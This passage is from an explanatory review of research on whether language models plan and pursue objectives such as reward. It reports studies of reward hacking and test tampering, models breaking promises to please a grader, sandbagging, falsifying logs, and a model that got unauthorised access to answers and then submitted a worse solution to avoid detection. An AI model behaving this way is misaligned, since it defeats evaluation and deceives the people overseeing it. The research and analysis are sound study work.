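Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard for planning in language models than a successful probe. For *latent planning*, they require that the model's internal representation of a later word or idea both causes the model to produce it and shapes the words before it. A model writing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may represent "Austin" early on, but it can produce "is" without knowing the answer. This is latent planning only if the representation of "Austin" helps to cause the "is".

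Researchers tested five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant". To choose "an" because of that ending, a model must already represent "accountant" in some form. The two smallest models always chose "a", which is more common in English. Performance improved with size, but only the 14-billion-parameter model correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time.

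The smaller models sometimes failed even when they had the knowledge they needed. In a similar task about dogs leaving a group, they could work out that one dog remained but would write "there are 1 dog".

To look for the cause, the researchers used transcoders, which are extra networks that break a layer's activity into features, each ideally tied to one concept. In the model with 14 billion parameters, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and they fed into features that promote "an". Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and multiplying their activity by five made it more likely in cases where the model had failed. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", presumably because the model writes "a" by default. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had some of the same features, but far fewer were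 active when they got the article wrong.

A trivial explanation for the effect would be that the features for "accountant" happen to promote "an" directly. To test this, the researchers held all the other features fixed while they boosted the planned word. The effect became much weaker, so most of it ran through intermediate features, as one would expect of a plan. Still, the plan covers only a word or two.

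### Rhymes and longer plans

Rhyming couplets need a longer plan. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Anthropic researchers found one in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model represented "rabbit" before it started the second line, which ended with "a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model instead wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the words before the rhyme to fit the new ending.

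Hanna and Ameisen found much less of this in Qwen3. Steering the larger models at the end of the first line changed the rhyme about 40% of the time, but the new second lines did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original ones did. The models usually retrieved the sound they had to match only near the end of the second line. The largest model sometimes prepared a short phrase such as "in the night", but planning many words ahead was rare at every size.

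Maar and colleagues tested 23 models and reached a more positive conclusion, reporting planning in models with as few as one billion parameters. They steered each model at a single token, using the average difference between first lines with two different rhymes. After steering, a couplet about a bird's wing ended in "bathed in a golden light" instead of "sing". To check whether the words before the rhyme prepared for it, they removed the first line and the final word, then had the model fill in the final word again. It chose the right rhyme more often than chance.

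That is a weaker test than Hanna and Ameisen's, because a model would also beat chance if it wrote without planning ahead and ended the line as soon as a rhyming word fit.

Where the steering works also matters. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the last word of the first line with the line break after it. If a model retrieves the last word only when it needs a rhyme, patching that word will change the rhyme even without a plan. A plan made before the second line begins could instead be stored at the line break.

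Probes detected information about the upcoming rhyme at the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break or at the last word with activations from a line with a different rhyme. The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme when they replaced the activations in every layer at once.

| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
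|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma model used the information at the line break. In that model, the influence moved from the last word to the line break around layer 30 of 62, largely through five attention heads, which carry information between tokens. The experiment used five pairs of prompts, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between this model and the others is very large.

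Greater size therefore makes future words easier to decode but does not ensure that a model uses them. The Llama model showed almost no effect, though it is more than twice as large as the Gemma model. Ma and Rui also measured only the final rhyme, so their result shows that the stored information causes a later word, but not that it shapes the words in between.

### Arithmetic from a bag of heuristics

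A model can also get correct answers without anything like a plan or a general procedure. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models, including Llama 3, answered short sums in a single step. The researchers found a large collection of simple rules, each held in a single neuron (one number inside a layer).

For 226 − 68, one neuron becomes active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises the scores of numbers from 140 to 165. Only 158 is raised by all three, so the network can produce the answer without any single neuron carrying out the subtraction.

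About 200 neurons per layer were enough to explain most of the performance of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the researchers could match 91% of these to a recognisable rule. When they switched off the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on the sums the rule applied to, and by much less on other sums. In a model with saved copies from throughout its training, the rules appeared early and accumulated gradually. There was no sign of an earlier general algorithm that the rules replaced.

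These are older models that treat a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes column-by-column subtraction difficult. The result also covers only immediate answers and may not hold for a model that writes out its working.

Later work suggests that a network can combine algorithms with heuristics. The chess network has a look-ahead mechanism whose results compete with rules of thumb about safety. In Qwen3, Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for choosing an article ("a" or "an") and completing a couplet. They expect models to learn planning piecemeal, starting with common and simple tasks. A language model could therefore accumulate many narrow planning mechanisms, much as it accumulates rules for arithmetic.

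### From a plan to an objective

Evidence from inside a network can show that a behavioural test missed planning or saw it where there was none. The Sokoban network's circles look aimless but serve its plan, and the chess network can calculate correctly yet play the wrong move. A fluent rhyme, however, may look planned when the model only retrieved a sound at the last moment. Patching can tell these cases apart even when the behaviour is the same.

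Inferring an objective from a plan is much harder. The Sokoban network was trained on only one kind of task, so finding its plan comes close to finding its goal. When a language model plans to use the word "accountant", the goal is to finish a sentence, and that goal lasts for a few words. The same model may plan its next sentence for an unrelated purpose, or not plan it at all. A model could therefore make many such plans with or without a single objective behind them.

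To show that a model pursues one objective across domains, researchers would have to find a representation that pushes its behaviour towards the same outcome in many different tasks. For example, they could find a feature that steers a purchasing agent towards one supplier, change it, and check whether the model's advice, code and summaries also stop favouring that supplier. None of these studies attempted this. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that researchers could start by tracing the causes of a whole action, such as a refusal or a recommendation, instead of a single word. That requires first identifying the pattern of activity that corresponds to the action. It also requires access to the model's activations, which outside testers usually lack for the leading commercial systems.

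## How training on reward changes the answer

If a language model pursues one objective across many kinds of task, that objective is most likely reward. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models on programming, mathematics and many other tasks, and a high score is the one thing all these tasks have in common. A model that pursued the score would be an optimiser, and it would do so even where the score differed from what its developers wanted. But training a model with rewards does not necessarily make it pursue them.

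### What a reward strengthens

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy directly from the rewards it earns. The simplest one, REINFORCE, runs the model on a task and then changes its weights θ by

Δθ = η · (R − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ).

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the model gave to the action it took at step t, and ∇ gives the change in the weights that would raise the logarithm of that probability fastest. R is the reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and η is a small step size. If the reward is above the baseline, the update makes every action in the run more likely. In a language model each token is an action, so the tokens of reasoning the model wrote before answering also become more likely.

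The reward enters the update only as a multiplier, so the update contains no information about what the reward measured. It strengthens whatever computation produced the actions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned only to run to the right. The reward strengthened that behaviour because running right had always led to the coin.

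Chance also matters, because an update can only strengthen something the model has tried. Suppose a coding model makes an honest repair with probability 1 − p and tampers with the tests with probability p. Honest repairs pass 20% of the time, and tampering always passes. If each approach has one adjustable weight, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that weight, the average update raises the weight for tampering by

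η · p · (1 − p) · (1 − 0.2).

The update is 0.008η when p is 1% and 0.2η when p is 50%, so tampering spreads slowly at first and about 25 times faster once it is common. When p is zero, the update is also zero, however much tampering would have earned. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes some exploits that models found by chance, received a reward for and then used more.

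### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, set out the best-known case against treating reward as a model's goal in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it earns a lot of reward and also reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, an agent rewarded for eating pizza would have to choose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. The definition is about behaviour, so an agent can meet it without representing reward internally or searching for it.

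By this definition, a model that tampers with tests is not necessarily a reward optimiser. If it tampers out of habit, it will probably do so even when nobody is scoring the result, and it may have no other way to cheat when the test files are locked. Reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the score was meant to measure, is therefore weak evidence that a model pursues reward.

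In 2023 Turner added a note restricting the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and the more widely used PPO. Model-free methods do not use a model of the environment to plan. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* recounts an objection from Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. AlphaZero is a clear example, because its look-ahead compares moves by their predicted chance of winning, and its training rewards winning.

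The argument seems to apply to language models, since developers often train them with policy-gradient methods. However, a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about how developers train and test AI systems, so it can work out what a grader, the automated process that scores its answers, is likely to check. If it does so and earns a high score, the update strengthens that reasoning as it would any other computation.

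Reasoning about the grader has an advantage over narrower habits because it is useful in many kinds of task. Suppose training consists of 100,000 runs spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works in only one kind can earn a reward at most 1,000 times, while reasoning about the grader can earn one 5,000 times even if it succeeds in only 5% of runs. Turner's argument shows that training does not automatically make a model pursue reward, but the same update could still have that effect on a model that understands its training.

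### Changing what the grader wants

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested models directly for reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeker and a model that aims to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers changed the models' beliefs about the grader and checked whether their behaviour changed.

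To give the models the new belief, the researchers trained them on invented news articles, memos and papers that described what the grader rewards. They could not just put the belief in the prompt, because some models recognised such prompts as tests. One model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers made about 4,600 documents for each belief and left out examples of AI systems acting on it, so that the models could not just imitate them.

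Each set of documents gave two authorities opposite preferences. In one version, for example, the grader rewarded double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership wanted single ones. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. If R is the share of answers with double quotation marks, the measure is

gap = R(grader wants double, leadership single) − R(grader wants single, leadership double).

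A positive gap means the model favours the grader. The authorities' wishes have to conflict because, in early trials, models inferred one authority's wishes from another's. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a coding style and concluded that the leadership wanted it too.

To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader instead, perhaps because the original model already favoured the grader.

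They then tested four saved versions of the model from the reinforcement learning run that produced OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during training. The gap changed little when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and leadership, so training had made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular. The growth was clear in short Python tasks but small or uncertain in some others.

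One task tests honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish the work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Swapping the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so the main effect of the documents was to make it honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Results were similar on a second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

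The late checkpoint seems to have learned a general strategy of finding out what the grader wants and doing it. A bundle of rewarded habits does not explain its behaviour well, because a habit of using single quotation marks or breaking promises should not reverse when the grader's supposed preference reverses. The reversal is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can push a model towards one objective.

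But this evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the researchers had to adjust their documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably. They treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a given range of situations. For example, a model might reason about graders when it writes code but rely on habits of pleasing users when it chats.

### The same hack with different causes

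Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward hack. Both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the programming task. On one coding-style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model.

Models that hack in similar ways can therefore differ greatly in how much they seek reward. The hack may have been more of a habit in Kimi and more of a way to satisfy the grader in gpt-oss-120b. Redwood's researchers had formed a similar impression while training the models. However, the documents were about OpenAI's grader, which Kimi may not have treated as its own.

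MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that training on overt reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those used in training (cited by Højmark and colleagues). If the model had learned only a set of narrow tricks, its behaviour on unrelated prompts would not have changed in this way. Pursuit of reward does not obviously explain the change either, since misbehaving on an unrelated prompt need not earn any reward.

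Anthropic's researchers and others have partly prevented the spread with *inoculation prompting*, which presents the hack as acceptable during training. The hack can earn the same reward with or without such a prompt, but the prompt changes what the model learns from that reward. This fits the policy-gradient account, in which what a model learns depends on what it was computing when it was rewarded.

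### Following a hint about reward

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler experiment, which tested whether o3's checkpoints would disobey a direct instruction in order to get a reward. The prompt contained an instruction to give one kind of number, odd or even, and a hint that the grader rewarded the other kind. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released version of o3.

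The researchers varied the hint to find out why. The late checkpoint still followed it when they replaced the word "reward" with "score" or "grade", but not when they used "cost" or "loss". A model that obeyed any hint in the prompt would have followed all four versions. The model also followed the hint when the researchers wrote it in Brainfuck, a programming language that is very hard to read. To do so, it had to decode the program step by step in its reasoning, so it took a longer route to the same outcome, as an optimiser would.

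Warnings reduced this behaviour but did not stop it. The model sometimes followed the hint even when told in the prompt that doing so was misaligned, or that a person would review the reasoning of any run that broke the instruction. In some of these runs, the model concluded that the threat was a bluff.

It is unclear whether reward was the model's final goal or a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights. A commenter argued that a model with a hidden long-term goal would not reveal itself by falling for such an obvious trap. One of the experimenters replied that the model had received no safety training, so it had little reason to expect misbehaviour to have bad consequences for it. He doubted that the model had a coherent long-term plan, but concluded that "we can't tell what it is". A model that seeks reward as its final goal and one that seeks it as a means behave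 alike when a grader is present. To tell them apart, a tester would have to remove the grader and convince the model that it was gone.

### Reasoning about graders

Reasoning about scores and oversight also became more common during o3's training, in tests of both ability and alignment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, on OpenAI's alignment research blog, use "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of a task. The share of runs with explicit remarks that a task might be an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% in the alignment tests but stayed at zero in the ability tests. In one test, metagaming increased while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the whole rise.

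This reasoning did not always change what the model did. In a test where the model could give an oversight board false answers, its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but ended near where it began. The rate of successful reward hacking in training also stayed very low, and the model showed no misaligned behaviour on two of the test sets from Anthropic's study of reward hacking. At least in this run, the model became more concerned with its grader without showing the broader misbehaviour that MacDiarmid and colleagues had found.

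Later safety training had uneven effects. The table compares the late checkpoint with the released o3.

| Test | Metagaming, before | Metagaming, after | Misaligned actions, before | Misaligned actions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Deliberately failing a test of ability | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

In an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. If safety training had replaced one objective with another, we would expect more uniform results. The large drop in the log test is also ambiguous, because the model may still reason this way but no longer write it down.

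Metagaming is much rarer in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its coding agent and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. The rates come from different models and are not comparable, but both suggest that models explicitly reason this way mostly when the situation resembles training or testing.

However, counts of written remarks can miss reward-seeking. In tests designed to elicit it, two of the o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of runs but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training runs, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, steering against the internal representation of the grader changed the model's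 behaviour and lowered its training reward, which is stronger evidence than a successful probe would be.

Some recent models have also cheated on scored tasks in elaborate ways. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn the contents of a hidden test set. An early version of Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the right answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Giving up part of the score to avoid detection looks more like planning than a habit of taking the highest available score, which would have produced the perfect solution. However, a single episode shows only that the model can reason this way.

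### Reasoning about later versions

A model that pursues only the reward for its current task has no reason to consider how that reward will change its successors. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), from Apollo Research, reports that GLM-5.3, a language model developed in China, occasionally reasoned about how its actions might shape future models. The researchers noticed this while reading transcripts from standard tests. For example, the model considered that training might reinforce a misaligned action and make similar actions more likely later. Nobody had prompted this reasoning, and the tasks did not mention training or future models.

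The researchers call this *update-aware reasoning*, and their best guess is that it developed from metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. A deceptive schemer could use the same reasoning to keep training from changing its goal.

Occasional reasoning in selected transcripts does not establish a lasting objective. The reasoning could come from what the model has read about AI training, and the model may reason differently in most other tasks. A better test would use documents like those in the o3 study to change the model's beliefs about whether developers will train on its answers. If the model protected the same goal in many different tasks, but only when it believed training would follow, that would be much stronger evidence for an optimiser.

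### When the reward itself is wrong

A model can also fail in a consistent way because it does exactly what its training rewarded. Hägele and colleagues allow for this by dividing bias into two parts:

bias = bias_mesa + bias_spec.

Bias_mesa is the average departure of the model's behaviour from its training objective. Bias_spec is the departure of that objective from what the developers intended. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) describes a common source of Bias_spec. People often reward a means to an end along with the end itself, as when a company wants working software but rewards passing tests.

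Suppose developers want 100-word summaries, but the graders score 130-word summaries highest. Bias_spec is then 30 words for every model trained on those scores. The table compares three models, with error measured from the intended 100 words.

| Model | Average length | Standard deviation | Bias_mesa | Total bias | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
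| Weak | 90 | 40 | −40 | −10 | 100 | 1,600 | 1,700 | 0.94 |
| Strong | 128 | 5 | −2 | 28 | 784 | 25 | 809 | 0.03 |
| Perfect by the graders' standard | 130 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 900 | 0 | 900 | 0 |

The weak model's errors are nearly all variance, partly because it tends to write too little, which hides most of the graders' preference for length. The strong model is much better at what training rewarded, so its remaining error is almost entirely systematic. Further improvement by the graders' standard then makes the summaries worse by the developers' standard, raising the error from 809 to 900.

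Hägele and colleagues worry that bias_spec would come to dominate in such cases, as greater ability reduces both bias_mesa and variance. They believe their own tasks had no meaningful fault of this kind, so their finding that errors become more scattered on long tasks doesn't show what happens when the reward is wrong. The finding is compatible with their conclusion that research on reward hacking and badly specified goals matters more if models are otherwise unlikely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

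Systematic errors still do not show that a model is pursuing its reward. The strong model might write 128 words out of habit, or because it believes graders like long summaries. If it came to believe that graders prefer 80 words, a model with the habit would still write about 128, while a reward-seeker would write shorter summaries. If it believed nobody would grade its work, we would still expect about 128 words from a model with the habit, but we could no longer use the graders' preferences to predict what a reward-seeker would do.

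## How model size and task length change the answer

In the summaries example, the stronger model's errors varied less, but it kept the bias that its graders had rewarded. When the reward is right, a more capable model should have less bias and less variance, and whether its remaining errors repeat depends on which falls faster. Earlier tests gave some reason to think that larger models are closer to optimisers, since a single ranking fits their choices better and they do more latent planning. The evidence from their errors is less uniform. It covers how often a model fails, how similar its failures are, and how long a task it can sustain, and these can change in different directions.

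### Larger models on easy and hard questions

Hägele and colleagues tested several Qwen3 models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on 5,700 MMLU questions. They sorted the questions into equal groups by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a rough measure of difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On the easy questions, error-incoherence fell with size, meaning that a larger share of the remaining error was consistent across attempts. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose slightly with size, though the trend was noisy.

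Bias fell with model size at about the same rate in every group of questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones. Error-incoherence is a ratio that rises when bias falls faster than variance, so a rise on hard questions does not mean that larger models answer them less consistently.

The fall in error-incoherence on easy questions doesn't show that larger models pursue anything more consistently, either. A test might have 100 questions with two options each. A small model answers each of 98 questions correctly 95% of the time and always misses the other two, so its error-incoherence is 0.67. A larger model answers each of the 98 correctly 99.9% of the time and still always misses the other two. Its error-incoherence is 0.05, because the random errors have almost gone and the two repeated errors remain. Those two might even be mistakes in the answer key, which the calculation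 assumes is perfect.

Hägele and colleagues repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 models. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size for Gemma but not for Llama. RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, points out that Gemma's error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. He thinks the rises for Qwen3 look like noise.

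Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the paper's three main comparisons show a robust link between intelligence and error-incoherence, and only the Qwen3 comparison is mixed. But the other two are the survey of experts' opinions and an experiment with very small networks, so the mixed result is the most relevant to language models. That result supports his more modest conclusion that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors less incoherent. Size also seems to matter less than the length of the reasoning, which had the stronger effect when the researchers used both to predict Qwen3's error-incoherence.

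### Networks trained to imitate an optimiser

The experiment with small networks used a task with an exactly known objective. Hägele and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to imitate a program that minimises

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b).

Here x is a point with four coordinates, b is the position of the minimum, and the matrix A sets how sharply the function curves in each direction. A has a condition number of 50, so the function curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another. A two-dimensional example is ½(x₁² + 50x₂²), a long, steep-sided valley with its minimum at (0, 0). From the point (1, 1), the steepest way down leads almost straight across the valley instead of towards the minimum.

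The program uses steepest descent with a fixed step length, so it always moves 0.005 in the direction the function falls fastest. The researchers ran it for 4,096 steps from each of 20,000 random starting points. Each training example paired a position xᵢ with the step uᵢ that the program took from it, both written as strings of digits. The networks, which ranged from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, learned to predict the digits of the step.

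To test a network, the researchers ran it on its own predictions, a procedure they call a rollout. The network predicted a step, the researchers added it to the current position, and the network predicted the next step from there. This continued for 2,048 steps, so any mistake affected the positions that followed. The researchers ran rollouts from 4,096 starting points and compared the endpoints with the true minimum.

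Larger networks followed the correct path for longer and finished with a lower error, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. Error-incoherence also rose during rollouts, but it levelled off sooner in smaller networks because they lost the correct path and stopped making progress. Hägele and colleagues conclude that networks learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

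The variance in this experiment comes from differences between starting points, not from randomness between repeated runs, because the networks always output the most probable digit and so follow only one path from each start. This variance is relevant to whether a system is an optimiser, since an optimiser should reach the same place from many starts. But averaging over starting points makes low bias a poor sign that a network has learned the objective. If the starting points lie evenly around the minimum, a network that never moves has an average endpoint exactly at the minimum, so it has variance but no bias, even though it has learned nothing.

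The function also has only one minimum, so a system can reach it by following the local slope, without information about the whole problem.

RobertM objected that bias can come from a lack of ability. This objection applies directly to the small networks, so he thinks they provide almost no evidence about how a misaligned superintelligent system would behave. Sohl-Dickstein found the distinction between ability and tendency unclear, because a lack of ability can itself cause a tendency. He also argued that trends in errors often continue from toy systems up to the most capable models, and said he trusts these trends more than thought experiments.

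Such trends have been a good guide to how total error falls as language models grow. But the balance between bias and variance depended on question difficulty even within MMLU, so there is little reason to expect the balance from a four-dimensional valley to hold for an agent running a business. RobertM's distinction also matters in practice, because more training on the calculation should help a network that cannot find the minimum but could make a system with a wrong goal better at reaching it.

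### Small errors over many steps

A slight improvement in reliability can make a great difference to a long task. An agent that never repairs a mistake, and whose steps each succeed independently with probability p, completes t steps with probability pᵗ. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% therefore raises its success rate on the 100-step task mentioned earlier from 37% to 90%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the length of task H that the agent completes with probability s:

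H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For a success rate of 50%, the longest manageable task, H, is 69 steps when each step is 99% reliable, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. The last improvement would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it makes H ten times as long.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to results from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person, and an agent's 50% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

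S(t) = 2^(−t / T₅₀),

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. Like a radioactive atom, the agent has a half-life. An agent that completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time.

Under this model, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its 80% horizon should be 19 minutes, fairly close to the measured 15. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's report, gives 80% horizons that are generally four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

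Ord thought a constant failure rate would suggest that tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. That would count against calling the agents optimisers, because an optimiser should find another way when something goes wrong. People's success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate predicts. This could mean that people correct more of their mistakes, or only that the data combined people of different abilities.

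### When the failure rate seems to fall

In February 2026, Ord changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, describes an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's results with a Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp[−(t/λ)ᵏ].

The scale λ sets how long the agent typically lasts before failing, and the shape k sets how its failure rate changes. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. As models improved, λ grew but k hardly changed.

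The curve's shape matters most when users need high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of about 9 minutes, but a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives 31 seconds. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody yet knows these horizons with any confidence.

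Another, simpler explanation for an apparent fall in the failure rate, which Ord mentioned in a footnote in 2025, is that some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent has a constant 10% chance of failing each minute on half its tasks and a constant 1% chance on the rest. It completes 63% of ten-minute tasks and 47% of twenty-minute tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, it would complete only 39% of twenty-minute tasks (63% squared). The agent seems to become more reliable after the first ten minutes because it has usually failed the hard tasks by then, so most of the surviving runs are on easy ones.

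Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves cannot rule out this explanation. The log-logistic curve is

S(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/T₅₀)^β].

An 80% horizon four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon corresponds to a β between 1 and about 0.77. Any curve with β in this range can come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant failure rate, or even from tasks in which the failure rate rises over time. The curve is therefore not evidence that agents recover from their mistakes.

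Repeated runs of the same task give more information about whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, the chance that two runs of a ten-minute task both succeed is the same as the chance that one run of a twenty-minute task succeeds. If the rate rises, the two short runs are more likely to both succeed. When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, none of the main analyses showed a falling rate. For all five leading models in the older dataset, and three of the five that could be compared in the newer one, the results pointed to a rate that rises during at least part of the task. But the evidence for a rising rate disappeared in the newer dataset when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people.

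The test also assumes that the first part of a long task is as hard as a short task. Zhao checked this with chains of arithmetic. At each step, the model multiplied the previous result by a number from one list and added a number from another. Each of 100 problems had a 24-step version and a 48-step version with the same first 24 steps. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters got those steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one.

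Most of the difference came from the longer lists in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps, and the longer lists accounted for about half of that drop. When Zhao gave the Qwen3 model the correct result of step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to about the level of a short task. So a long task can be harder from the beginning, and agents may fail on it for reasons unrelated to how they pursue a goal.

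Estimated horizons for newer models are long but uncertain. In February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but an 80% horizon of only 63 minutes. The test suite in METR (2026) has 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The formula pᵗ also assumes that a mistake does not change the chance of the next one. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning. The prompt contained a dictionary that gave each word a number. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong.

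Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested were almost perfect on the first turn. But without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, kept a correct total for 15 turns less than half the time. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would keep a correct total for 69 turns about half the time. Larger models stayed correct for more turns than smaller ones, although the smaller ones could also do each step and were nearly as accurate on the first turn.

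Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. More errors in the history led to more errors at that turn. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when the history had no errors, so increasing size had largely solved the problem of handling a long text. But these models still made more mistakes after seeing their own.

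This makes an average error rate misleading. Suppose a model makes an error on 1% of turns until its first error and on 20% of turns afterwards. Over 100 turns it averages about eight errors. If those errors were independent, only one run in 4,000 would have none. Instead, 37% of runs have none, and the rest average more than twelve. A tester who reads one bad run may see a consistent fault, even though it began with a chance error that most repeat runs would not make at the same point.

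Written reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, which were then as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of correct answers. Their reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers, and deleting the history also helped models that did not reason. The trading agents that continued another agent's drift had a similar weakness, but reasoning did not reliably fix it, perhaps because an agent that manages a portfolio can't ignore what it already holds.

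The researchers also measured how many additions a reasoning model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent and permanent, GPT-5 would be making about one mistake in 9,800 steps. Without written reasoning, the largest models they tested, including DeepSeek-V3, could do no more than six additions.

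### Consistency on easy questions

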